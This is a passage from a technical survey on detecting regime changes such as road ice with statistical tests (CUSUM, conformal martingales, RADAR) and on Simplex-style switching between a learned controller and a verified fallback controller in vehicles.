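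The chi-square test is also equally sensitive in every direction, so it is less sensitive than a targeted test when the designers know what kind of change to expect. In a simulation in *Sparse Fault Detection in Linear Systems* (2026), a chi-square detector covering 99 directions needed about 5 decibels more signal to detect a brief fault than a test built for faults of that kind.

### A bank of models

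A large residual shows that the model is wrong but not why. The deceleration in the example was 1.0 m/s² less than predicted, and a 10% downhill slope on dry asphalt would cause the same shortfall if the model assumed a level road. A *bank of models* runs a prediction for each regime the designers have thought of, in parallel, and compares how well each fits.

Each model's fit can be converted into a probability for that model. With normal errors, the likelihood of a reading under a model is proportional to e^(−c/2), where c is the chi-square sum for that model's residuals. Each model's new probability is its previous probability times this likelihood, rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The table assumes that ice has a low starting probability and that the same reading arrives three times with independent errors.

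| Model | Predicted deceleration and yaw rate | Chi-square | Before | After 1 reading | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, level | 2.8 m/s², 0.13 rad/s | 10.25 | 98% | 63% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Dry, 10% downhill | 1.8 m/s², 0.13 rad/s | 4.0 | 1.9% | 28% | 30% | 6% |
| Ice (μ = 0.3), level | 2.0 m/s², 0.11 rad/s | 0.25 | 0.1% | 10% | 67% | 94% |

The yaw rate distinguishes ice from a downhill slope, because a car can still turn on a slope. Identifying the regime also helps the system choose the right override, since a car on ice needs a different response from a car going downhill.

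A bank of models can only identify regimes that it includes. If a tyre goes flat and the bank has no model for that, the probabilities still add up to 1, and the least wrong model may end up near 100%. Designers can guard against this by running the chi-square test on the best-fitting model as well. They also need to set a minimum probability for every model. Like CUSUM's floor at zero, this keeps earlier evidence from delaying the detection of a change.

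### Conformal p-values and betting

All these limits depend on knowing how large ordinary errors are and how often they occur. *Conformal* tests replace that knowledge with ranks. The detector gives each reading a score, lower for readings that fit worse (minus the size of the residual would do), and compares the newest score with all the earlier ones. In the form that Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use, the p-value of reading n is

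pₙ = (number of lower scores + θ × number of equal scores) / n

The count of equal scores includes the reading itself, and θ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the 1,000th reading fits worse than all but four of the others, its p-value lies between 0.004 and 0.005.

On an unchanging road, the newest reading is equally likely to take any rank, so the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the errors. A run of small p-values is evidence of a change. The detector adds up this evidence by betting imaginary money that the p-values are not evenly spread. It starts with a capital of 1 and, for example, multiplies it by 1.5 − p after each reading. A p-value of 0.05 then raises the capital by 45%, and a p-value of 0.95 lowers it by 45%. When the p-values are evenly spread, the factor averages 1, so the bets are fair and the expected capital stays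 at 1. The sequence of capital values is then called a *martingale*.

In 1939, Jean Ville published an inequality showing that a non-negative martingale starting at 1, such as the capital of a gambler betting at fair odds, has at most a 1/c probability of ever reaching c. A monitor that raises an alarm when capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% probability of raising a false alarm, however long it runs. The bound is slightly cautious. For one conformal test with a 5% limit, *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) calculates that the threshold could be 18.7 instead of 20, or 11.2 if monitoring stops after 200 readings.

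Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row are enough to take the capital from 1 past 100. But repeated fair bets usually lose money in the long run. With the factor 1.5 − p, the capital typically shrinks by about 4% per reading on an unchanging road. After ten seconds it is around 10⁻²⁰, and it would take 134 consecutive p-values of 0.05 to bring it past 100. After an hour it would take more than 40,000, or about seven minutes of readings. Vovk and colleagues hold back part of the capital to slow the loss. They also propose CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts versions, which measure growth from more recent starting points.

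Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the delay of the plain martingale can grow in proportion to the time before the change. For the CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts versions, it can grow with the square root of the average run length, so an average run length of 3.6 billion readings can mean a delay on the order of 60,000 readings. Their method starts a new round of betting at every reading and learns the score from the data. As false alarms become rarer and changes come later, its delay approaches log(average run length)/D, the same figure that the delay law gives for a detector that knows both distributions in advance. The proof requires independent readings and a long period of normal data before the change.

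Conformal tests make one assumption, *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the readings is equally probable. Independent readings from one fixed distribution satisfy it. Readings from a moving car generally don't, because successive slip readings are correlated and traffic thickens towards evening. A conformal alarm then shows only that the order matters, which is nearly always true on a real road. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), which sets its alarm threshold conformally, acknowledges that seasonal drift breaks the assumption. It adjusts the threshold as errors occur and treats the guaranteed false-alarm rate as a target. Using residuals as scores reduces the problem, since a good model removes most of the predictable variation, but whatever the model misses remains in the scores.

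### Harmful and harmless changes

Even a perfect test for change would raise many useless alarms, because a detectable change can be harmless. Snow on the verges changes every image from a car's cameras, but the car needs no override if the road itself is clear. Harmful changes can also be hard to notice, since black ice may leave the images almost as they were.

Vovk and colleagues met the same difficulty when they trained models on white wines to predict quality ratings from chemical measurements, then switched to red wines. A score based only on the chemistry raised the quickest alarms, after a median of 27 to 29 wines depending on the alarm rule. It would have been just as quick if the predictions had stayed accurate. Scores based on prediction errors took between 51 and 721 wines, but they respond only when the quality of the predictions changes.

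Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, monitor harm directly by tracking a model's *risk*, which is its average loss, such as its error rate. They choose a tolerance for increases in risk, such as five percentage points. They calculate an upper confidence limit for the original risk from labelled data collected before deployment, then update a lower confidence limit for the current risk whenever true labels arrive. They raise an alarm when the current lower limit exceeds the original upper limit plus the tolerance. In their simulation, with 1,000 labelled examples, the original upper limit was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With a five-point tolerance, they would therefore raise an alarm for a model with a measured error rate of 10% once the lower limit for its current error rate exceeded about 17.5%.

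The lower limit must hold at all times simultaneously. An ordinary confidence limit with a 10% error probability is valid for only one check. When Podkopaev and Ramdas repeatedly checked such a limit as data arrived in a simulation, its false-alarm rate soon exceeded 10%. The limits they propose keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below the chosen level. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) obtains a similar guarantee with a betting-based statistical test.

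Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a small network on handwritten digits distorted in several ways. Only shifting the digits sideways or at an angle, the distortion that would bother a person least, consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance. In photographs with three levels of fog, only the thickest consistently caused an alarm.

The method is of limited use for a car because, when conditions may keep changing, its guarantee covers the average risk since monitoring began, so earlier low risk masks a recent increase. If a model makes 5% errors during an hour of dry driving and then 50% on ice, the average takes seven and a half minutes on ice to rise from 5% to 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every reading, but the guarantee then covers only the average run length.

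The method also needs true labels. A car gets some of them almost immediately, because it can measure its actual deceleration a tenth of a second after predicting it. But only an emergency shows whether its following distance was long enough. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues) instead uses a second model to estimate the first model's errors. This removes the wait for labels, but the second model was also trained on past data and may fail in the same new regime.

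### Testing whether the decision is still good enough

A rise in risk can also be the wrong trigger. Rain lengthens stopping distances for every driver, so the expected loss from driving at 15 m/s may rise even though 15 m/s is still the best speed. Conversely, the expected loss from a decision can stay the same while a much better option appears. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) makes this objection to Podkopaev and Ramdas and proposes a test called RADAR, which compares the current decision with the best available one.

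RADAR estimates the *optimality gap*, which is, under current conditions, the expected cost of the deployed decision minus the lowest expected cost of any permitted decision. If ice raises the expected cost of driving at 20 m/s from 3 to 9 units, and the best permitted speed is now 12 m/s with an expected cost of 4, the gap is 5. Users of the test must know the general form of the cost, but they need not know how the original decision maker weighed its parts, such as travel time against crash risk. The test has three steps.

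1. From data recorded before the change, find the weights under which the deployed decision comes closest to being the best choice. This is *inverse optimisation*, since it starts from a decision and recovers the objective.
2. Split the recent data at random into two halves, and use one half to calculate the best decision under those weights.
3. On the other half, compare the costs of the two decisions. Raise an alarm if √m × (average difference − tolerance)/(standard deviation of the differences) exceeds a normal limit, where m is the number of observations in that half.

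With 100 held-out observations, an average difference of 0.3, a tolerance of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, the statistic is 2.0, above the 5% limit of 1.64. Splitting the data matters because the new decision was chosen to do well on the first half, so testing it there would exaggerate its advantage.

For continuous monitoring, RADAR repeats the test on a moving window of recent observations and divides the permitted false-alarm probability by the number of planned checks. An alarm typically comes within about one window after an abrupt change, provided the gap is large enough to measure. Zheng and colleagues prove that a decision adequate for two regimes is also adequate for any mixture of them, so mixing data from before and after a harmless change in one window does not make the decision inadequate. The false-alarm guarantee is approximate and improves with window size.

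In one experiment, images of clothing, footwear and accessories represented units of demand, and the deployed decision was how much shelf space to give each group. A harmless change replaced some kinds of clothing with others without changing the group totals. A harmful change altered the totals in a direction chosen to have little effect on the cost of the existing allocation. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm in 50 repetitions, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

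| Change and strength (0 to 1) | RADAR | Test for any change in the images | Test for a rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, 0.9 | 6% | 100% | 6% |
| Harmful, 0.3 | 14% | 6% | 2% |
| Harmful, 0.6 | 38% | 28% | 10% |
| Harmful, 0.9 | 68% | 66% | 4% |

RADAR did not flag the harmless change, but it missed about a third of the strong harmful changes. The cost-based test did badly partly because Zheng and colleagues designed this change to evade it.

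Zheng and colleagues also applied RADAR to the police zones of Atlanta, where one plan grouped 78 patrol areas into six zones from December 2011 to March 2019. The test used weekly workloads and response times, and it first raised an alarm in June 2016. A standard change detector was above its threshold at every check from the start. In support of the alarm, they cite an earlier analysis, co-written by Zhu, that found an 18% rise in workload variance in 2017, and the 2019 plan, which cut workload imbalance by 43%. This evidence makes the alarm plausible, but it is one retrospective case, and nobody knows when the old plan stopped being good enough.

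The method's main limit is that the form of the objective must be known. If the assumed form leaves out something that matters, the estimated gap may have little to do with real harm. An engineer can write down an objective for patrol zones, but a network trained to imitate human drivers never had an explicit objective for driving. The weights in the objective can also be ambiguous. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, about 41% of all possible weightings were consistent with the deployed decision. After small harmful changes, the decision was adequate under some of these weightings and inadequate under others. More data from after the change cannot settle such a case, so the absence of an alarm is inconclusive.

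The gap may be zero even when every speed the car is permitted to choose is dangerous. In that case, RADAR would give an alarm only if the permitted decisions included stopping or handing over control.

### Changes hidden by feedback

A controller can hide a regime change by compensating for its effects. If the brakes fade on a long descent, a controller that tracks a target deceleration applies more brake pressure, and the car slows as planned. The deceleration residual stays near zero until the brakes can no longer produce the target deceleration. The rising brake pressure would have revealed the problem earlier, so a detector should monitor the controller's commands as well as their results.

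Feedback can hide much of a failure's effect on the output. In a simple example, each output is 0.8 times the previous output, plus 0.4 times the command, plus random noise. The best command is −2 times the previous output, which cancels that output's contribution and leaves only the noise. If the command loses half its effect, the same controller leaves 0.4 times the previous output uncancelled, and the variance of the output rises by 19%. With a threshold of 22, a CUSUM that used only the size of each output would need around 2,700 readings to detect this, or 27 seconds at 100 readings a second. A CUSUM that also used the dependence between successive outputs would need about 230 readings.

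If both coefficients halve, the best command is still −2 times the output, and the output is still pure noise. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (Madhusudanarao and Singh, 2026) excludes changes of this kind from its guarantees. Its detector raises an alarm when average output power over a window exceeds the noise level by half of a known minimum gap. The excluded changes are harmless for steadying the output, but they may matter for safety if they reduce how far a command can push the system in an emergency.

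If the changes it covers are far enough apart in time, the method detects every one with high probability and raises no false alarms. However, the proof prescribes a very long window. For the 19% rise in variance and outputs that stay within three standard deviations of the noise, an hour's monitoring would need a window of tens of millions of recorded outputs. Constants in such proofs are usually pessimistic, but a guarantee that depends on so long a window would be no use to a car.

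### Drifting baselines and unmeasured quantities

Designers often let a detector's baseline adapt so that worn tyres or a new road surface don't cause repeated false alarms. The baseline can then also absorb a slow, harmful change. Suppose the baseline is a running average with a time constant of 10 seconds, and frost shifts the readings by 0.01 standard deviations per second. After ten minutes, the readings have moved by 6 standard deviations but are only 0.1 standard deviations from the baseline. A CUSUM built to detect shifts of half a standard deviation would drift downwards throughout.

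The baseline for conformal p-values adapts over time, because each new reading joins the set that later readings are compared with. In some of the wine experiments, the martingale stopped growing after several hundred red wines because red wine had become normal relative to that set. The problem is more severe if the controller supplies the scores and also keeps learning. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines this arrangement as a failure of exchangeability.

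Filters that reject outliers have a similar effect. Discarding the 5% of readings with the largest residuals as probable glitches reduces the average squared residual of the rest from 1 to about 0.76. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) therefore warns against judging the accepted readings by the usual chi-square limits. On ice, the filter would discard the readings with the most evidence of the change. Keeping a fixed baseline alongside the adapting one, and testing all readings before discarding any, avoids both problems but causes more alarms for ordinary wear.

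None of these methods helps if the change does not affect the measurements. A car cruising on black ice comes close to this case. If the readings have the same distribution before and after the change, D is zero and the delay law gives an infinite delay. Processing the data differently cannot help, because a transformation can lose information about the change but never add any, as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove for scores. More often, the change is only partly hidden. *Sparse Fault Detection in Linear Systems* shows that an unknown starting state can account for part of a fault's effect, so a test responds only to the rest.

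### Passive detection and probing

Another way to detect a failed assumption is to disturb the system and observe the result. *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) calls a method passive if it uses only measurements from routine operation and active if it adds a test signal. For example, a cruising car could brake briefly to measure its tires' grip.

*Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) compares identifying the correct model from a set of candidates with and without a test signal, using a simulated system under feedback control. Without the signal, it was impossible to identify the correct model reliably. With a small, limited-energy signal added to the input, the method identified it after 400 time steps while the outputs stayed close to their targets.

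Probing is riskier on a road. To tell from braking force alone whether μ is 0.3 or 0.8, the car has to request a deceleration of more than 2.9 m/s², because gentler braking produces the same force on both surfaces. Braking that hard for a fifth of a second slows the car by only 0.6 m/s, but in a bend it could start the skid that the detector is meant to prevent, and the driver behind will notice. Probing is safest on a straight, empty road, before the car needs the answer. The algorithm of Madhusudanarao and Singh instead probes at the start and after each alarm, using random inputs. This is an efficient way to learn a new regime, but it is unsuitable for a car that has just hit ice, which should not brake at random.

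### Confirming an alarm

A second test can filter out false alarms before they lead to an override. The simplest kind requires several consecutive alarms from the first test. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) labels a robot "suspect" after a set number of consecutive alarms and "faulty" after a larger number. If readings are independent and 1% of ordinary ones cause an alarm, the probability that three given ordinary readings all do so is about one in a million. But if each reading after a real change has a 60% probability of causing an alarm, the probability that three given readings all do so is only 22%. Consecutive false alarms are also much more frequent when readings are correlated.

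Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised and explainable authorization of change point in multivariate industrial data*, use a different test for confirmation. After a fast detector proposes a change, the test compares the data before and after it by several criteria, including average, spread and the relations between variables, and then authorises or dismisses the change. They report that the two-stage procedure did 23 times better than the first stage alone, measured by a percentage error, not a false-alarm rate. They also note the trade-off that the second test can dismiss a real change, which they call "false rejection".

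Their second test removes statistically insignificant changes but can keep harmless ones. On the industrial compressor they studied, most changes in the measurements came from changes in operating state, and few came from damage. A planned change of load is highly statistically significant but needs no alarm. To dismiss it, the test would have to assess harm, as RADAR does.

The delay law shows when confirmation is worth the time. If the second test lets through one false alarm in a hundred, the first can raise a hundred times as many, which lowers its threshold by log(100), or 4.6. This saves 9 readings for a shift of one standard deviation and 37 for half a standard deviation. If confirmation takes longer than that, detection is slower than with a single CUSUM at the original threshold. Since CUSUM already makes the best use of the signal it monitors, testing the same signal again cannot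 be expected to help. Confirmation has to use new information, such as a camera image, a reading from the other axle or the result of a brief probe.

The deadline also runs from the change, so part of it has passed by the first alarm. If the deadline is 2 seconds and the first alarm comes after 0.44 seconds, at most 1.56 seconds remain for confirmation. Estimating when the change began would show how much time is left. *Conformal Changepoint Localization and Root Cause Analysis with Corrupted Observations* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that returns a set of possible starting times containing the true one with a chosen probability. The method works on a completed recording, though, and corrupted readings can make the set too large to be useful.

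A car can slow down at the first alarm and save harder braking or a handover until a second result confirms it. Slowing from 20 to 18 m/s shortens the stopping distance at μ = 0.3 from 68 m to 55 m, and a false alarm delays the passengers by a few seconds.

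## Theory of switching to a fallback controller

Slowing down at the first alarm leaves the automated controller in charge. A stronger override hands control of the car to a different controller, which helps only if that controller can still bring the car to safety from its current speed and position. The best-known design for this is the *Simplex architecture*. Engineers first used it to upgrade control software while a system was running, as Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) explain in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*. It has since become a popular way to deploy learned controllers, which are usually too complex to verify before use.

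### The parts of a Simplex architecture

The *advanced controller* runs the system in normal conditions and may be an unverified neural network. A *decision module* chooses between it and the fallback controller at every control step. The module lets the advanced controller's command through only if the fallback controller could still keep the system safe afterwards.

If the car's fallback controller stays in lane and brakes as hard as the road allows, its recoverable set contains every state in which the obstacle is farther away than the stopping distance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) separates such states from those that are safe only for the moment. For example, a car moving at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time.

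Engineers can calculate the boundary of the recoverable set in advance, so that the decision module only has to check whether the next state is inside it. This calculation may be intractable for complex systems, in which case the module can run a simulation instead. It predicts the car's state one step ahead under the proposed command, simulates full braking from there, and accepts the command if the simulated car stops short of the obstacle.

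Auto GCAS, which keeps F-16 fighters from hitting the ground, works by simulation, and a human pilot takes the place of the advanced controller. Its fallback rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as the instructor was shouting over the radio for the third time to recover.

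### The safety argument

The guarantee depends on three premises.

1. The system starts in the recoverable set.
2. The decision module always switches before the state leaves that set.
3. From every state in the set, the fallback keeps the system safe.

If all three are true, no command from the advanced controller can cause an accident. Either the command keeps the state in the set, and the same reasoning applies at the next step, or the fallback takes over from inside the set and succeeds. The argument doesn't depend on how the advanced controller makes its decisions, so it applies to a neural network or a human pilot.

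*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues) proves a version of this argument in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. This version allows for a monitor that checks the state only every τ seconds and so has to switch earlier. In one example, a drone meets an intruder head-on between buildings, and its fallback moves it sideways with acceleration A. Moving sideways by the required separation D takes √(2D/A) seconds, and the two aircraft approach each other at up to twice the maximum speed V. The drone therefore has to switch while they are still D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)) apart. If D is 50 m, A is 4 m/s² and V is 20 m/s, this distance is 250 m with continuous monitoring and 270 m with a check every half-second.

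*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* by Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) describes the usual way to allow for the time between checks. The decision module uses a set shrunk by the largest change that the worst command could cause in one control step. For the car, the worst command is full acceleration. At 20 m/s, with steps of 0.05 s and a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², the switching point on a dry road moves from 25 m before the obstacle to about 27 m.

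The decision module also needs correct data about the system's state. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a failed navigation unit must not cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore has to check its inputs, and its requirements forbid an automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed.

### Safety filters

A Simplex architecture either passes on the advanced controller's command unchanged or replaces it completely. A *safety filter* instead changes the command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe, which it finds by solving an optimisation problem at every step.

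For the car, let the margin be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. A typical filter limits how fast this margin may shrink, for example to 10 m per second when the margin is 10 m. On a dry road at 20 m/s, this rule permits any command at 65 m from the obstacle. If the car is still travelling at 20 m/s at 45 m, the filter lets it hold its speed but not accelerate. At 35 m it requires braking at 3.9 m/s², half of what the road allows, and at 25 m it requires full braking. The Simplex car would continue without intervention until 27 m and then brake fully.

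Researchers disagree about whether switching or filtering gives smoother commands. Hobbs and colleagues say that switching can make commands jump back and forth, a problem called *chatter*, and that filters of this kind avoid it but need more computation. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, associate chatter with filters instead, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn a constraint on and off repeatedly. They add that the filter's optimisation may have no solution, or may not finish before the next command is due. Both accounts are plausible, since a smooth formula can still give an unsteady command when its inputs are noisy. The 2026 paper did not test a filter alongside its switching design, so it does not settle the question.

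Another compromise is to blend the two controllers' commands, with more weight on the fallback near the boundary. This can be dangerous when the controllers disagree. If one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands can send the vehicle straight into it.

### How a regime change breaks the argument

All three premises refer to the recoverable set, which the engineers calculated for one regime. With μ = 0.8, the decision module lets the advanced controller continue at 20 m/s until the broken-down lorry is 27 m away. If the road has iced over and μ is now 0.3, the fallback brakes at once, but the vehicle still hits the lorry at over 15 m/s. Every part has worked as designed, and the proof was correct for a dry road. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly.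 A safety filter that uses the wrong μ fails for the same reason.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) therefore says that the decision module must know the assumptions behind the fallback's guarantee, because it can rely on the fallback only while they hold. In a changing environment, checking that they still hold requires a regime-change detector.

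Even a perfect detector cannot always prevent a crash. If the lorry is 50 m away when the ice begins, the car is already outside the recoverable set, and even an immediate alarm would be too late. To stay safe if ice could begin at any moment, the car would have to keep 68 m from every obstacle even on dry days, plus extra distance for detection and switching. If the controller always assumed ice, the car would need only the 68 m.

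A detector therefore cannot provide a complete safety guarantee with less loss of performance than permanent caution. It still reduces risk because a regime change lasts. Most changes probably happen when no obstacle is close, and an early alarm then protects the car at every obstacle it meets while the ice remains.

Applying conservative limits all the time can restrict a system more than safety requires. *Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms* (Wong, Schierman et al.) gives an example from jet engines, where a fixed schedule limits acceleration to prevent the compressor from stalling. Engineers set the schedule for an engine at the end of its life, so it is stricter than a new engine needs. NASA's advanced controller instead estimates the engine's actual stall margin and uses the fixed schedule only as part of its fallback.

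### Recalculating the recoverable set

A decision module could also update the recoverable set as conditions change. This is easiest when the module already simulates the fallback at every step, because then, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, only the simulation parameters need to change. For the car, μ would change from 0.8 to 0.3. However, the predictions may be less accurate for longer simulated manoeuvres, and braking on ice takes more than twice as long as on a dry road.

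Maderbacher and colleagues extend a precalculated set of safe states while the system runs. When the advanced controller proposes a command that would leave the set, the fallback takes over, and the software tries to prove that the fallback would have been safe from the avoided state. If the proof succeeds, the software adds that state to the set and permits the command next time. Otherwise, it searches for a short sequence of commands that leads from that state back into the set. This reduces unnecessary switches, but the proofs still use the original model of the system. If that model assumes a dry road, the software would add states from which a car on ice cannot stop.

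Jäger and colleagues (2026) instead prepare a separate set of states for each range of conditions. Their delivery robot must stay within 1 m of a planned path whose curvature varies. Before deployment, they divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges. For each range, they calculated the positions and headings from which a simple path-following fallback returns to the path safely. This took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback. While driving, the robot estimates which curvatures it may meet during a recovery and uses only the states that appear in all the corresponding sets. The check takes 0.03 milliseconds on average.

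If designers did the same for friction, they would prepare one set for μ between 0.2 and 0.3, another for 0.3 to 0.4, and so on. If the estimate only placed μ between 0.3 and 0.8, the car would have to satisfy the strictest set in that range, the one for 0.3 to 0.4. A narrower estimate therefore lets the advanced controller do more, but the guarantee no longer holds if the estimated range excludes the true value.

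The robot's task is easier than the car's because the robot can calculate the coming curvature from its planned path, whereas a car cannot predict ice from its own. Even so, averaging over many waypoints can underestimate sharp transitions, and using only a few makes the estimate sensitive to noise. The prepared sets also cover only the conditions chosen at the design stage, so they give no guarantee on surfaces the designers did not consider.

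In the trials, the researchers reversed the advanced controller's steering and recorded how far the robot strayed from its path before the fallback controller brought it back. The results depended heavily on the model.

| Test | Prediction 0.05 s ahead | Prediction 0.5 s ahead | Prediction 0.75 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with the same model as the proof | under 1 m in all 4,000 runs | not tested | not tested |
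| Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, circular path | up to 3.3 m | up to 0.8 m | up to 0.5 m |
| Physical robot, circular paths | up to 11.4 m | up to 1.1 m | up to 0.7 m |

The proof required predicting only one control step (0.05 s) ahead. This was far too short on the physical robot, and even with a 0.5 s prediction the robot broke the 1 m limit three times when it could switch between two fallbacks. With 0.75 s, it stayed within the limit in all 70 interventions. The researchers found this value by trial and error, so the protection on the real robot depends partly on testing, not on the proof alone. Seventy successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%.

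### The time budget

Recalculating the set helps only if the system learns about the change in time. Suppose the road turns to ice when the lorry is 80 m ahead, and the car continues at 20 m/s. The fallback needs 68 m to stop. That leaves 12 m, which the car covers in 0.6 s, for the detector to raise an alarm and the fallback to take effect. In general, the car stops in time if

v × (detection delay + switching time) + v²/(2μg) ≤ distance to the obstacle at the change

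Here μ is the friction after the change, and v²/(2μg) is the distance the fallback's response requires. The deadline for the alarm is the time left after subtracting the switching time. If the brakes take 0.1 s to reach full force, the deadline in this example is 0.5 s.

The CUSUM detector for a shift of one standard deviation appears fast enough, with an average delay of 0.44 s at one false alarm per 10,000 hours. But its delay varies, so it would still miss roughly three changes in ten. For a shift half that size, the average delay is 1.8 s, and Hariharan and colleagues' production-car classifier takes around 3 s, so both would usually be too late.

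The budget depends strongly on speed, because a slower car needs less room to stop and takes longer to cover the remaining distance. In the table, the same lorry is 80 m ahead when the road turns to ice.

| Speed | Stopping distance at μ = 0.3 | Time left for detection and switching |
|---|---|---|
| 22 m/s | 82 m | none |
| 20 m/s | 68 m | 0.6 s |
| 18 m/s | 55 m | 1.4 s |
| 15 m/s | 38 m | 2.8 s |

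Slowing from 20 to 18 m/s more than doubles the time available. In freezing weather, slowing down slightly before any alarm may therefore help more than a much better detector.

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines a related quantity called the *fault-tolerant time interval*. This is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The time to detect the fault plus the time to react to it must be shorter than this interval. The standard covers only malfunctions of the vehicle's own systems, so ice does not count as a fault under the standard. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but cannot cope with its surroundings.

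The fault-tolerant time interval also differs from the deadline. On ice, the interval would be 4 s, the time the car takes to reach the lorry without braking. The deadline is only 0.5 s, because the fallback has to begin long before the collision. Adding up times can also be misleading. A full stop on ice takes 6.8 s, longer than the 4 s interval, yet a car that starts braking within 0.6 s still stops before the lorry, because braking delays its arrival. For a moving vehicle, it is safer to calculate the budget in distance.

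### Returning control

After an override, the decision module must decide when the advanced controller may take over again. If it returns control as soon as the state is back inside the recoverable set, the car may brake until it is just inside, accelerate until it is just outside, and brake again, several times a second. This wears out the brakes and alarms the passengers. Rapid switching can even make a system unstable when either controller alone would keep it stable.

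One remedy is a *minimum dwell time*, which requires the fallback to stay in control long enough for the system to settle. In the 2025 paper by Jäger and colleagues, the advanced controller regains control only once this time has passed and its next command would keep the state in the safe region. A less strict version, the *average dwell time*, permits some quick switches if the average time between switches is long enough.

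*Hysteresis* uses a stricter condition for returning control to the advanced controller than for taking it away. Mehmood and colleagues switch to the fallback when the worst possible command could take the system out of the recoverable set in one step, but switch back only when the margin is larger than m such steps could use up. If steps last 0.05 s and m is 20, the advanced controller then has about a second before another switch can occur. Jäger and colleagues (2026) use hysteresis without a fixed dwell time, returning control once the robot is well inside a small region around its path. Changing how far inside the robot had to be made no systematic difference in their simulations, so those tests give little evidence of how much hysteresis the robot needs.

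These rules depend only on the system's state, which is not enough after a regime change. A car that has stopped on ice, well short of the lorry, is deep inside the recoverable set and is still there ten seconds later, but an advanced controller that assumes μ = 0.8 would drive off as if the road were dry. The system needs either evidence that the old regime has returned or an advanced controller suited to the new one.

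A second detector can detect the return to a dry road by running CUSUM with the dry-road and ice distributions exchanged. Unlike with the first detector, a false alarm is worse than a late one, because it switches the car to a controller unsuited to ice, whereas a late alarm only prolongs a slow journey. The second detector should therefore have a higher threshold. This adds little delay when the signal is clear: doubling the threshold from 22 to 44 raises the average delay from 0.44 s to 0.88 s. But a stationary car produces no slip readings, so it would have to move off slowly under the fallback controller to collect them, or wait for a person to release it.

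Many Simplex designs avoid the problem by never returning control. Wong and colleagues considered this for their jet engine, where a difference of more than 1% between measured and estimated values would trigger the fallback. In simulations, monitored values often crossed their limits briefly and then recovered. They write that staying on the fallback for the rest of the flight after one such event would be safe but perhaps overly conservative.

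Switching to a fallback controller is safe only if the fallback is safe. *Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) compared one-way and two-way switching in a driving simulator. With one-way switching, the car never finished one of the four tracks in 30 attempts, because the safety controller also failed there every time it drove alone. On the other three tracks, two-way switching cut the median journey time by 27% to 39%.

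Returning control too readily was also harmful. Luo and colleagues tested a simple rule that returns control to the advanced controller whenever it looks better at that moment, and a planner that first simulates possible futures and penalises frequent switches. When they permanently blocked a camera partway through each run, the simple rule failed to finish 33 of 120 runs and the planner failed to finish 6. The planner needs time to compute, but this delay matters less than it would when switching to the fallback in an emergency, because the fallback is already in control.

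### The cost of cautious switching

Proofs about complex systems usually rely on conservative approximations, so they leave out some states from which the fallback would succeed. The decision module then overrides the advanced controller unnecessarily. Maderbacher and colleagues, and both papers by Jäger and colleagues, treat this as a serious weakness because the advanced controller is there to perform better than the fallback.

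Unnecessary overrides can also reduce safety. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, and they would lose its protection. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system's requirements were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. To define interference, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the researchers decided that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment.

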